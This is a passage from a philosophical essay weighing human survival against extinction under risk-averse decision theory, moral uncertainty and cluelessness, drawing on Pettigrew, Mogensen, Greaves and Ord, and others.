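Extinction is still worth 10⁴, so it is now the better prospect. Squaring cuts the weight of the long happy future from about 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻¹⁰, but it doubles the weight of the long miserable one to about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The miserable future now has about two thousand times the weight of the happy one, even though it is a hundred times less likely.

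Mogensen calculates that extinction is the better prospect when the exponent exceeds about 1.38. Someone with that exponent would prefer 39 birds for certain to an even chance of 100 or none, which is not extremely cautious. For a donation that changes the risk of extinction only slightly, the threshold is about 1.41. Pettigrew uses an exponent of 1.5 and finds that the result holds under large changes to the probability of extinction and to the size of the donation's effect.

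The result is much less secure if long happy futures are more likely. With r(p) = p², and a long happy future still a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one, survival becomes better once the long happy future has a probability above about 2 percent. At 10 percent, the long happy future gets a weight of 0.01, and the long miserable one gets only about 0.002. Squaring shrinks a probability of one in 100,000 far more, proportionally, than a probability of one in ten. Anyone who thinks a long happy future is a serious possibility can therefore be quite risk-averse and still favour survival. If long happy futures are only ten times as likely as long miserable ones, however, they need a probability above about 20 percent.

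Changing what counts as good has a smaller effect. Pettigrew allows that a long happy future would contain art and science whose value has no counterpart in the miserable one. If this made the happy future about three times as valuable, a person with an exponent of 1.5 would favour survival. A person with an exponent of 1.6 would not favour survival even if the happy future were eight times as valuable.

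### Caution on behalf of others

So far the argument applies only to people who are risk-averse. Pettigrew thinks it may apply to everyone, because the decision affects other people, and we should not take risks with their lives based on our own attitude to risk.

He bases this on Buchak's principle that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude, so that they cannot reasonably complain that we took too great a risk. She suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. That weighting gives r(½) = 1/6, or an exponent of about 2.6, far above 1.38. Because we don't know how future people will feel about risk, Buchak concludes that decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious, and she uses this to support strong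 action on climate change.

Pettigrew thinks Buchak's rule contains some truth but is too strict, because it would forbid taking a risk for someone who has only a one-in-a-million chance of objecting. In his example, the leader of eight roped hikers must decide, without time to consult them, whether to climb a section where a fall would badly injure the whole group. Five would take the risk and three would not, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He proposes that, whenever a choice might cause harm, we average the risk functions of everyone affected and give extra weight to the more cautious. Since most people seem to be risk-averse, the average for any future population probably would be too. He remains agnostic about the conclusion, because many readers will take it as a reason to reject the total view or the idea that only outcomes matter.

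In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply to Pettigrew in *The Monist*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) argue that the hikers' leader should turn back because going on would expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general. Their explanation is simpler than Pettigrew's and does not require giving extra weight to cautious people.

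They also argue that deferring to future people's attitudes can make a choice impossible to get right. Suppose a woman could have a child in her unsettled twenties or a different child in her thirties. The first would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious about risk. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life, and would grow up willing to take risks. If she has the first child, then by that child's attitude to risk she should have waited. If she has the second, then by that child's attitude she should have taken the gamble. Pettigrew's rule might avoid this problem if every possible future population were about equally cautious, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think that is unlikely.

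In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) objects that respecting other people's risk attitudes does not fit with caring only about good outcomes. In a version of his example, somebody draws one of a hundred tickets to determine how well off two people will be. Both people have the risk function p².

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
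| First policy: Afryea, Beom-seok | 2, 0 | 5, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Second policy: Afryea, Beom-seok | 2, 0 | 2, 5 | 2, 0 |

The second policy has a higher risk-weighted value for Afryea (2 instead of 1.99) and for Beom-seok (0.05 instead of 0.024). Respect for their attitudes to risk therefore favours the second policy, although both policies produce the same total whichever ticket comes up. Even if the first policy gave each of them a tiny bonus, making its total certain to be higher, both would still prefer the second.

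If we want to respect people, we should work out how good each policy is for each person and then combine the results. But we can't do this for people who may never exist. Someone who is never born has no level of welfare, not even zero, so a gamble in which they might never exist has no risk-weighted value for them. Extinction and survival differ mostly in who will exist, so this way of respecting people gives almost no guidance on choosing between the two.

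Pettigrew replied to an earlier draft that we need to justify only our choice of risk function to the people affected, not our choice of policy. But if we chose the first policy in the table, we could hardly tell Afryea and Beom-seok that we had respected their attitudes by using their shared risk function, because every risk function rates the two policies equally when applied to the total. Mogensen's objection is strong against the claim that everyone must be cautious on behalf of future people, but it does not count against people being cautious on their own account. Mogensen accepts that people with the same beliefs and values may reasonably differ about survival because they have different attitudes to risk.

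### Whether extinction is the safe choice

Even a very cautious person has better ways to avoid a miserable future than extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that working directly against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming may be more effective. For any given reduction in the chance of misery, making a mediocre or happy future more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk.

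They also doubt that anyone could hasten extinction without increasing the risk of misery. Nobody expects everyone to agree to stop having children, so the feasible means would be things like engineered pathogens, war or reckless AI development. If these failed to kill everyone, they might leave the survivors much worse off.

In Pettigrew's model, very little improvement is needed to make reducing extinction risk worthwhile. Lowering the risk by one in 100,000 raises the probability of every surviving future, including the miserable one, by about one part in 100,000. If this effort also makes the miserable future less likely by that proportion, a cautious person has no reason to oppose it. A treaty that prevents a world war could easily do this, but tracking asteroids might not. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't deny that extinction now might be better than extinction later if those were the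 only options, so their argument leaves open whether a cautious person should support *pure* risk reduction.

They concede that risk-weighting can also undermine the argument from option value. Suppose our planet and a neighbouring one have a 70 percent chance of both becoming utopias, worth +100 each, and a 30 percent chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each. With r(p) = p², the gamble for one planet is worth −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, so extinction, worth zero, is better. If we wait, we have an even chance of being able to reach the other planet and prevent civilization there, after which we would end our own.

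| | Other planet is a dystopia | Nobody lives on either planet | Other planet is a utopia | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We die out now | 30% | – | 70% | −2 |
| We wait | 15% | 50% | 35% | −15.5 |

Waiting is worse, even though it might prevent a gamble that the cautious person thinks nobody should take. It halves the chance of each extreme, but the weight of the utopia falls from 0.49 to about 0.12, while the weight of the dystopia falls only from 0.51 to about 0.28. The example is unrealistic, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether it is a good reason to reject the theory. But people who want survivors to have time to learn more should not assume that cautious people will value that time.

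Mogensen argues that extinction isn't safe either. Pettigrew's model gives extinction a fixed value because it counts only human welfare, but animals would live on after most catastrophes, and a successor might treat sentient beings far worse than we would. In the model, with r(p) = p², extinction is as bad a prospect as survival if it has about a one in ten million chance of leading to something as bad as the long miserable future. This is almost exactly the probability Pettigrew assigns to that future if humanity survives. We would need to be very confident to say that a world left to an unknown species or an AI system is safer than that.

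### What happens elsewhere in the universe

A risk-averse person who cares about total welfare also has to consider welfare that nobody on Earth can affect. In Mogensen's example, with r(p) = p², a certain gain of 2 is better than an even chance of gaining 1 or 4, which is worth 1.75. Now add a background level of welfare that may be 0, 5 or 10, with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 percent. The total is then worth 5.4 with the certain gain and 5.57 with the gamble, so the gamble is better.

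This happens because risk-weighting depends on where an outcome ranks among all possible totals. Losing the gamble is the worst possible outcome when there is no background uncertainty. But when the background varies, winning with a background of 0 gives a lower total than losing with a background of 5. Winning and losing therefore get more nearly equal weights, 0.39 and 0.61 instead of 0.25 and 0.75, and the risk-averse person chooses more like an expected-value maximizer.

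Mogensen adds a background of this kind to Pettigrew's four futures. He gives a 60 percent probability to there being no welfare beyond Earth, 20 percent to a universe full of suffering worth −10²⁵, and 20 percent to a universe full of happiness worth 10²⁵. With this background, survival is better than extinction for whole-number exponents up to 21. At an exponent of 2, adding the background changes survival's risk-weighted advantage over extinction from −1.9 × 10¹² to about +5.5 × 10¹³. A very cautious person is concerned mainly with the possibility that the universe is full of suffering. Within that possibility, the miserable human future gets more weight relative to its probability than the happy one, about 1.25 times as much with an exponent of 2, 7 times with an exponent of 10 and 87 times with an exponent of 21. The happy future outweighs the miserable one at these exponents because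 it is a hundred times as likely, but it no longer does at an exponent of 22.

Mogensen calls his numbers very crude, but the result does not require such high probabilities. With an exponent of 2, survival is still better if each of the two extreme backgrounds has a probability of only 1 percent. The result does require uncertainty about the rest of the universe on a scale far larger than anything at stake on Earth. The argument would not work for someone who was sure that there was no life beyond Earth.

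The reply creates a problem for people who find risk-weighting attractive. If background uncertainty makes cautious people behave like expected-value maximizers about human survival, it will often do the same in smaller decisions, including those that made risk-weighting seem plausible. Defenders could apply risk-weighting only to the part of the world that their choice affects. That would restore Pettigrew's result, but they would then have to explain why a person who cares about total welfare should ignore most of it.

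### Utility with limits

Distant facts can also matter in orthodox decision theory, under which people should maximize expected *utility*, a measure of how strongly they prefer outcomes. The standard axioms, extended to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, require utility to have an upper and a lower limit. Otherwise a person could prefer a gamble to each of its possible outcomes. Total welfare has no such limits, since there could always be more happy or miserable people, so utility cannot always be proportional to it.

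A natural utility function is S-shaped, steepest around a world that contains nothing of value and flatter toward both extremes. One example is u(w) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), with welfare w measured in very large units. If the rest of the universe is worth +3, an even chance of adding or losing 1 lowers expected utility from 0.953 to 0.931. If the rest is worth −3, the same gamble raises it from 0.047 to 0.069. People who think the universe is mostly good should therefore be cautious about human survival, while people who think it is mostly full of suffering should be willing to gamble on it. Mogensen adds that if the curve bends gradually enough, even the whole human future may be too small for the curvature to matter, in which case expected value is a good approximation.

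## Combining the verdicts under moral uncertainty

How F compares with B depends on the moral view, and few people can be certain which view is right. Someone deciding whether to support work against extinction therefore needs a way to take several views into account. An invented case shows how the main proposals differ. Suppose a person has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.5 in the total view, 0.3 in a person-affecting view that counts only people already alive, and 0.2 in a suffering-focused view. Suppose also that extinction is worth zero on every view, while survival is worth +100 on the total view, +1 on the person-affecting view and −w on the suffering-focused view, for some positive number w.

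### Weighing, voting and bargaining

Among philosophers who think moral uncertainty should affect our choices, the most common proposal is to treat it like uncertainty about facts. The *expected choiceworthiness* of an option is its value on each theory, multiplied by one's credence in that theory and summed over all the theories. For survival it is

0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × w = 50.3 − 0.2w

Survival is the better choice if w is below 251.5, and extinction is better if w is above it. A view that the person thinks is probably false can therefore determine which choice is better if its stakes are high enough. People reason this way about facts when they lock their bicycles, even though theft is unlikely on any given day. Conversely, a theory on which all outcomes are equally good makes no difference, even at a credence of 0.999, because it adds the same amount to every option.

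A simpler rule is to follow the theory one finds most credible. In the invented case, that is the total view, so the rule favours survival. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) object that the rule's verdict depends on how one counts theories. The total view has several versions, which disagree about what welfare is. One version of the person-affecting view counts only people alive now, and another counts everyone who will exist whatever we do. If the person divides their 0.5 credence in the total view equally among three versions, and their 0.3 credence in the person-affecting view equally between two, no version has a credence above 0.17. The suffering-focused view, at 0.2, is then the most credible, so the rule favours extinction, although the person hasn't changed their mind about anything.

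The rule can also reject an option that every theory rates as nearly best. In an example from Rozendal, Jenny has 51 percent credence in a theory that values option A at 100 and option B at −100, and 49 percent in a theory that reverses those values. Both theories value option C at 99. Her favourite theory recommends A, even though there is an almost even chance that choosing it is horrific. The expected choiceworthiness is 2 for A, −2 for B and 99 for C.

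Another approach is to imagine a *moral parliament*, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. If the delegates simply vote, survival wins by 80 to 20. Splitting a theory into versions doesn't change the result, because the delegates of every version of the total view vote the same way. But the result would also be the same if w were a billion, so it doesn't reflect how much is at stake under each theory.

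Bargaining can take some account of this. Suppose humanity could also survive with safeguards, such as strict limits on creating digital minds. These safeguards would reduce the value on the total view by a tenth and prevent nine tenths of the harm on the suffering-focused view.

| | Extinction | Survival | Survival with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view (0.5) | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Person-affecting view (0.3) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
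| Suffering-focused view (0.2) | 0 | −w | −0.1w |

Suppose a lottery decides the outcome if the delegates fail to agree, with an 80 percent chance of survival without safeguards and a 20 percent chance of extinction. The lottery is worth 80 to the total view's delegates, 0.8 to the person-affecting ones and −0.8w to the suffering-focused ones. Survival with safeguards is the only option that all three groups prefer to the lottery, so they have reason to agree on it whatever w is. If a majority vote settled disagreements instead, survival without safeguards would win, and the total view's delegates would have no reason to give up a tenth of that outcome's value for safeguards.

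### What fixes the stakes

Of these methods, only expected choiceworthiness gives a verdict about survival and extinction that changes with w, but it is unclear what could determine w. Greaves and Ord compare four people at welfare +50 with sixteen people at +25. The larger population is worse by 25 on the average view and better by 200 on the total view. With equal credence in the two views, the larger population has higher expected choiceworthiness if these numbers are compared directly, but the smaller one does if every value on the average view is first multiplied by a million, which leaves that view's rankings and ratios unchanged.

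Rozendal finds the same difficulty with views that give suffering extra weight. Suppose the future would contain 200 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, which is worth +100 on the total view. On a view that gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness, there are two natural ways to state its value:

- If happiness counts as much as it does on the total view and suffering counts ten times as much, survival is worth 200 − 1,000 = −800.
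- If suffering counts as much as it does on the total view and happiness counts a tenth as much, survival is worth 20 − 100 = −80.

The two versions rank every pair of futures identically, but in the invented case, the expected choiceworthiness of survival is −109.7 if w is 800 and +34.3 if w is 80.

One proposal is to compare theories where their content overlaps. This works quite well for the total and person-affecting views, which can agree on the value of an extra year for someone alive today and disagree only about whether people not yet born count. The total view and the weighted view could agree about happiness or suffering, but not both. An advocate of the weighted view could say whether she thinks suffering is worse than the total view implies or happiness is less good, but many people who accept the view have probably never considered the question.

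Another proposal is that each theory comes with a scale that is valid across all theories. The two versions of the weighted view are then different theories, and a person should divide their credence between them. The −800 version has more influence on the result because more is at stake on it. Giving it a little under 0.05 of the 0.2 credence, and the other version the rest, is enough for extinction to have the higher expected choiceworthiness. Greaves and Ord also mention a subjectivist position, on which each person must settle on some scale but may reasonably choose among many. Two people with identical credences could then reach opposite verdicts about survival without either making a mistake.

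*Variance normalization* rescales the theories, without relying on their content, so that each one's values for the options have the same variance. This is meant to give theories with equal credence equal influence. If the only options are survival and extinction, the gap between them becomes the same size on every theory. If we set that gap to 1, survival scores 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.6 whatever w is, so the method gives the same verdict as the vote.

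This result can change when another option becomes available. Suppose people could also achieve a magnificent future, worth +10,000 on the total view, +1,000 on the person-affecting view and −w on the suffering-focused view. The large new values shrink the normalized gap between ordinary survival and extinction to almost nothing on the first two theories, while the gap on the suffering-focused view stays large. Ordinary survival now scores about −0.41, which is worse than extinction, even though there is no new information about either. Normalizing over all possible options instead of only the available ones would avoid this, but Rozendal notes that it requires knowing the range of possible futures and how to distribute probabilities over them. According to Mogensen, MacAskill and his co-authors defend normalizing over only the available options in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), partly because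 people can use this method in practice.

### When more people are at stake

Greaves and Ord argue that in large populations, the choice of scale often stops mattering. Suppose we add a person at +1 to a population whose average is +10. On the total view, this is an improvement of 1 whatever the size of the population. On the average view, it makes things worse by 0.82 if there were ten people before, but by less than a billionth if there were ten billion. Even if we multiplied the average view's values by a million, the total view would still determine the verdict in large enough populations. Greaves and Ord call this *overpowering*, and others call it swamping. By contrast, variable-value views agree with the total view only when there are few people.

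Extinction is similar, because the loss on the total view grows without limit as the possible future population grows, while the benefit to present people of taking a risk does not. Greaves and Ord assume that humanity will last another million years in expectation, with seven billion people per century, and that people today could reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1 percent of their lifetime welfare. This sacrifice gives up the equivalent of seven million lives and saves 700 million in expectation. If one extra unit of welfare for a living person has the same value on both views, the net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view. The sacrifice is then worthwhile for anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about 1 percent of their credence in the person-affecting view. For settling 100,000 planets, the ratio of gain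 to loss is a hundred million.

These numbers depend on humanity lasting a long time. With Thorstad's background risk of 20 percent per century, humanity can expect to last only four more centuries, and the sacrifice saves 280,000 lives instead of 700 million. It would then be a mistake even on the total view. Humanity's expected future must be at least a hundred centuries for the sacrifice to be worthwhile on that view, let alone for that view to outweigh another.

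Swamping also doesn't settle the dispute between the total view and suffering-focused views. Rozendal points out that on views that give suffering extra weight, the harm also grows without limit. Doubling the population doubles both the +100 and the −w, so their ratio stays the same.

Some theories can outweigh the total view even at low credence. One that isn't on Greaves and Ord's list is the egalitarian view that adds up the welfare differences between every pair of people, a sum that grows faster than total welfare as the population increases. In the earlier example with half of all people at 40 and half at 60, a future with more than ten trillion people was bad overall on that view. If someone has a credence of one in a thousand in that view and is otherwise sure of the total view, the expected value of the future is negative once there are more than 10¹⁶ people. Mogensen makes a milder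 version of this point, that someone who thinks the Gini coefficient is probably the right measure of inequality will still end up following the additive measure if the population is large enough.

Critics call this *fanaticism*, because a theory that someone is almost sure is false can dictate what they do. Greaves and Ord agree that the charge is sometimes fair, since a tiny credence that it is very good to set cats on fire for fun shouldn't guide anyone. They compare such cases to meeting an unarmed mugger who promises a reward of any finite size in return for your wallet. If your credence that he is telling the truth is above zero, a large enough promise gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value. They think decisions about extinction are more like insuring a house, which is sensible even though the house will probably never burn down. They say an honest inquirer's credence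 in the total and critical-level views should probably be at least 1 percent, given how little philosophers agree about population ethics.

That is a good defence of the extinction calculation, where the required credence is about that high, but a weaker defence of the method in general. Expected choiceworthiness implies a version of the repugnant conclusion, with lives barely above some critical level, even for someone with almost no credence in theories that imply it. Greaves and Ord accept that this may be a reason to modify the method for extreme cases, but they don't propose a modification. Under narrow variance normalization, swamping can't happen when there are only two options because, as Mogensen notes, no theory then has more at stake than another.

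### A lean toward pessimism

Averaging across theories can also affect the verdict when no theory has extreme stakes. Mogensen argues that plausible theories are not spread evenly around the total view. Some philosophers think inequality is bad in itself and others think it is neutral, but he knows of no plausible view on which it is good. Someone who is fairly sure that only total welfare matters, but has some credence in egalitarianism, will therefore act roughly as if inequality were slightly bad. If Mogensen is right that continued history increases inequality, this lowers the value they place on survival.

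The same applies to critical levels, which are zero or positive on every plausible theory that adds up lives one by one. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in the total view and 0.4 in a critical level of 5 values a new life at welfare x at

0.6x + 0.4(x − 5) = x − 2

and so acts as if certain of a critical level of 2. Mogensen finds this somewhat disturbing, because most lives may fall well below any positive level high enough to be plausible. Rozendal similarly considers it unreasonable to give happiness more weight than suffering, so uncertainty about that weight also pushes in one direction.

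Acting as if the critical level were 2 differs slightly from being certain that it is 2. If future people would have welfare of +3, survival is worth +1 per person at a critical level of 2. But if someone with 60% credence in a level of 0 and 40% in a level of 5 could learn the true level first, and would choose extinction if it were 5, the expected value would rise to 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 per person. Someone certain that the level is 2 would expect to gain nothing from this information.

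A lower value for new lives does not always favour extinction, because it also lowers B. In the earlier example with 14 trillion barely happy wild animals, the total view favoured extinction, but any critical level above about 0.026 reversed that verdict. A 3 percent credence in a universal critical level of 1, with the rest in the total view, would therefore be enough to favour survival.

Mogensen adds that credence in average utilitarianism could offset credence in a positive critical level, since negative average welfare in the background population acts like a negative critical level. But we can't tell whether they cancel out without a common scale for comparing the two views.

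Some asymmetries also favour survival. Many people think knowledge, art or humanity itself has value apart from welfare, and few think these things make the world worse in themselves. Someone who gives such views a little credence will treat humanity's existence as having some extra value, unless they think achievement should be averaged over history. Mogensen's examples are therefore good evidence that moral uncertainty lowers the value of an average new life, but much weaker evidence that it lowers the value of survival overall.

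### A parliament in practice

The research organisation Rethink Priorities built a *Moral Parliament Tool* that lets users try several of these methods. Users assign delegates to worldviews, and the tool divides a budget among hypothetical projects. The worldviews differ in how much weight they give to animals, future people, suffering and risk. One project, the Cassandra Fund, would raise public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. By default, the tool treats this project's success as more than a thousand times as large as the success of a tuberculosis project.

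When every worldview has the same number of delegates, the Cassandra Fund does poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining (which looks for deals that benefit all parties) and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities made the benefit ten times larger, the fund did well under the first two methods but still not under approval voting. Approval voting requires broad support, and making the future more valuable doesn't win over delegates who care only about people alive now.

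Rethink Priorities also modelled the effective altruism movement, using a 2019 survey. About two thirds of respondents identified as utilitarians, and a quarter of those leaned toward negative utilitarianism. The parliament's options were nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

| Method | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| Favourite theory | Preventing catastrophes |
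| Expected choiceworthiness | AI safety and shrimp welfare |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Several causes, with little for global health |
| Nash bargaining | The widest spread of causes |

The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of moral view. The results from Rethink Priorities' tool are weak evidence about which projects are best, because its researchers found it hard to agree on the inputs and chose the default benefit sizes partly so that each worldview would rank the projects in an intuitive order. The tool also compares work to reduce extinction risk with other charities, and doesn't compare survival with extinction.

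The survey covers a small and unusual group, and when a decision affects everyone, it matters whose credences determine the seats in the parliament. *Democratising Risk* argues that the dominant approach to studying existential risk does not represent what people in general want, and recommends a wider range of approaches and democratic deliberation. Unlike a parliament imagined by one person, actual deliberation can change the participants' views as well as combine them.

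### Whether moral uncertainty should guide choice at all

The philosophers Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman reject combining the verdicts of different moral theories, because they think that what we should do depends on which theory is true, not on how confident we are in each. Harman argues that sincerely believing a false moral theory does not excuse acting on it. Weatherson argues that good people care directly about things like other people's suffering, not about doing whatever scores highest across theories. Brian Hedden doubts that every theory yields the numbers that expected choiceworthiness requires, or that anyone can compare those numbers across theories. He concludes that there is no useful sense of "ought" that depends on moral uncertainty.

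*Decision making under moral uncertainty* (Sepielli 2018) discusses the comparison problem and two other worries. The first is that we may also be uncertain about how to respond to uncertainty, for example about whether to use voting or weighing. The second is whether it makes sense to have an intermediate degree of belief in a moral claim. This is hardest to answer if moral judgements express something like desires instead of beliefs. A desire has a strength, but the method requires both how sure someone is and how much is at stake. *Moral Uncertainty* criticizes several attempts to get both from desires. One of them makes a person's moral certainty depend partly on how strong their desire to act morally is compared with their other desires, which implies that falling in love would make them less certain of their moral views.

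In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) defends taking moral uncertainty into account, arguing that what is rational for people to do depends on their beliefs about what is valuable. Greaves and Ord argue that telling people to follow the true theory doesn't help someone who can't tell which theory that is.

Weatherson and Harman are right that credences do not affect which outcome is better. If the suffering-focused view is true, survival may be worse than extinction no matter how many people had good reason to choose it. But a rule of always doing what is best on the true theory would rule out option C for Jenny, because C is second best on both of her theories, even though it is plainly the sensible choice. In the invented case, the rule would also exclude survival with safeguards unless the person-affecting view were true.

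## Whether the sign can be estimated at all

Settling on a moral view would still leave the problem of forecasting. Someone certain of the total view would need to estimate how likely it is that a future with people would be better than a world without them. That depends on the aims of agents who don't exist yet, on whether larvae suffer, and on what might replace us. In Tremlett's discussion thread, one participant wrote that they had no idea, and called this the most honest answer from an impartial perspective. Philosophers use the term *cluelessness* for this inability to tell, even roughly, which of two options would have the better consequences overall.

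### Harmless and troubling ignorance

Greaves (2016) argues in *Cluelessness* that some ignorance of this kind is harmless. Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, so some couples conceive different children, whose actions change history. These effects don't fade with time, and they are unlikely to cancel out, because the sum of many independent gains and losses tends to drift further from zero as their number grows. The chance that helping her makes the world better in the end is therefore close to one half. But for every story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The unforeseeable effects add nothing to the difference in expected value, so that difference depends only on the help itself.

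This reasoning gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. Many philosophers distrust that principle because the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If we know only that a book's cover has a single colour, the chance that it is red is one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if the options are "red", "blue", "green" and so on. Greaves thinks the principle still holds when the possibilities mirror each other exactly, as they do in the example of the old woman.

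The arguments about survival have no such symmetry. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's point that few agents aim at bad things is a different kind of consideration from the record of factory farming. Greaves calls such cases complex cluelessness, where there are substantial reasons on both sides and it is unclear how to weigh them. She adds that no plausible principle requires equal probabilities just because the arguments are inconclusive. If she is right, the even odds in *Axiological Cluelessness* need a separate defence, since 50 percent is as precise a claim as 70 percent.

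### A range instead of a number

Some philosophers respond with *imprecise credences*, degrees of belief represented by a range of probabilities instead of one number. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability of black justifies both preferences, because the first requires it to be below one third and the second requires it to be above one third.

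*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) examines the *maximality rule* for choosing with such ranges. Under this rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. Suppose survival would be 10 units better than extinction if things go well and 10 units worse if they go badly, and the evidence supports any probability of the good case between 35 and 75 percent. Then F − B runs from −3 to +5. A project that raises S by one percentage point is worth between −0.03 and +0.05, so under the rule neither funding it nor leaving the risk alone is better.

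This differs from a tie because, if the two options were exactly equal, a side benefit worth 0.01 would make the project better. Here it only moves the range to between −0.02 and +0.06, which still includes zero. Greaves thinks something like this may explain why cluelessness is uncomfortable when ordinary ties are not. Few people agonize over two equally good options, but it is disturbing if there is no definite answer about which option is permissible.

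When good and bad futures were equally likely, any chance of stopping a bad one was enough to favour survival. But if a good future has a probability of only 35 percent and extinction is worth zero, survivors would need a 46 percent chance of stopping a bad future for survival to break even. One critic also points out that preferring survival because it keeps options open already assumes that people will eventually use those options to increase welfare.

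Mogensen admits he cannot prove that reasonable ranges are so wide, and ignorance alone does not make them wide. Suppose an urn contains, for every coin biased toward heads, another equally biased toward tails. Someone who draws a coin does not know which way it is biased but should still be exactly 50 percent confident that it will land heads. Mogensen relies instead on the intuition that our evidence about the long-term future is very ambiguous.

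An effort's effect on S can be as uncertain as the value of survival. Mogensen notes that there is no good evidence that efforts to prevent extinction work, and little prospect of getting any. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) cites Friederich's examples of how such efforts could backfire. Reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a weapon. Even if F − B were certainly +5, an effort that might change S by anything from −0.2 to +1 percentage points would be worth between −0.01 and +0.05.

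### Futures nobody has thought of

The range so far covers only futures that someone has imagined. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that we cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter, and that our intuitive comparisons don't account for them precisely enough. Kollin and colleagues represent such futures with a "catchall", a single possibility standing for everything we have not thought of. There is no principled way to choose the catchall's probability, and philosophers of science have the same difficulty with theories nobody has proposed yet.

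An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the futures we can imagine make F − B equal to +5, and the catchall has probability c and an average value between −20 and +20. At its lowest,

F − B = 5(1 − c) − 20c

which is negative if c is above 20 percent. To be confident that survival is better, one would have to be sure that the chance of a future unlike any yet imagined is below that. This is a bold claim about the next million years.

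Past work on the subject gives some reason to doubt that unimagined futures are like the distant effects in the old woman's case, which favour neither option and cancel out in expectation. When Riché took other civilizations into account, for example, the estimated value of averting extinction fell by about three quarters. If new considerations often have effects that large, it is reasonable to expect more of them, and we shouldn't assume they will balance. But this is a reason to widen the range, not to move it toward favouring extinction.

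According to a later summary, also called *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni's conclusion is that nobody is justified in preferring any action over another on the basis of its total consequences. The argument applies only to impartial altruism, so it does not imply that nothing we do matters. Someone could still protect humanity out of loyalty to their children or love of what people have made.

### Whether evolution made us optimists

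*Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* (Buhler 2025) gives a reason to distrust the optimistic end of the range. The belief that reducing extinction risk is good in the long run rests on judgement calls. Buhler suggests that evolution may be a better explanation for these calls than their being true, because it may have favoured creatures who believed that having descendants is good. If this bias could make an optimist's estimate of 75 percent up to 40 percentage points too high, the reasonable range is 35 to 75 percent, as in the example above.

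A commenter replied that a plausible story about evolution is not a finding of evolutionary psychology. Many people also feel that creating happy lives has no value in itself, which is hard to explain if selection strongly favoured the opposite view. The response was that only people with an opinion about the long-term effects are relevant, and most of them think reducing the risk is good.

Evolution surely gave people a desire for children, but that desire is far removed from a belief about total welfare over millions of years. Buhler's argument also does little to undermine observations such as that laws forbid cruelty far more often than kindness. It is more worrying when people judge how much can be inferred from such observations about a civilization unlike any that has existed. Since a biased estimate may still be correct, the argument supports agnosticism at most, not pessimism.

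### Acting on a best guess

Defenders of precise probabilities reply that we have to act anyway, and that a rational person settles on some number without having to claim that the evidence requires it. Someone whose best guess is 55 percent puts F − B at +1 and should favour reducing the risk, while someone whose best guess is 45 percent puts it at −1 and should not, at least if the effort changes nothing else.

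Refusing to choose a single probability also has a drawback, which Mogensen acknowledges with an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. Adapted to survival, the example involves two projects, one that gains 15 if survival would turn out better and loses 10 if it would not, and another that does the reverse. If the probability that survival would turn out better ranges from 35 to 75 percent, the expected value of each project could be positive or negative, so the maximality rule permits refusing each in turn. But anyone who refuses both gives up a guaranteed gain of 5. People with imprecise credences should therefore judge such projects together.

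Another rule is to judge each option by the lowest expected value in its range. This rule always gives an answer, but if extinction is certainly worth zero and F could be −3, it ranks extinction first. Mogensen objects that rationality surely does not require such extreme pessimism.

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that ranges are open to the same charge of arbitrariness as the single numbers they replace. Someone who can't explain why their probability is 55 percent instead of 50 may also be unable to explain why their range starts at 35 percent instead of 51. If it started at 51, F − B would be positive across the whole range and reducing the risk would be better. Carr thinks we should be uncertain about what to believe, which leads back to a kind of precise view. Kollin and colleagues reply that calling precise probabilities arbitrary and then demanding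 precise probabilities about which probability is right is nearly incoherent.

Lennertz's *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* develops Sarah Moss's suggestion that people with imprecise credences must identify with a precise one when they make a decision. On this view, someone could support work to reduce extinction risk based on a 55 percent guess that it is good, without pretending to know more than they do, and someone else could equally oppose it.

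*Should you go with your best guess?* defends declining to give an estimate. We may have no reason to think an intervention is good in expectation for the far future, and also no reason to think it is bad or exactly neutral. We can always produce a best guess, but that doesn't show the guess contains any information. If one more persuasive essay would move a person's guess that an intervention is good from 55 to 45 percent, that guess is a poor basis for choosing a career.

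### Whether ordinary altruism is equally groundless

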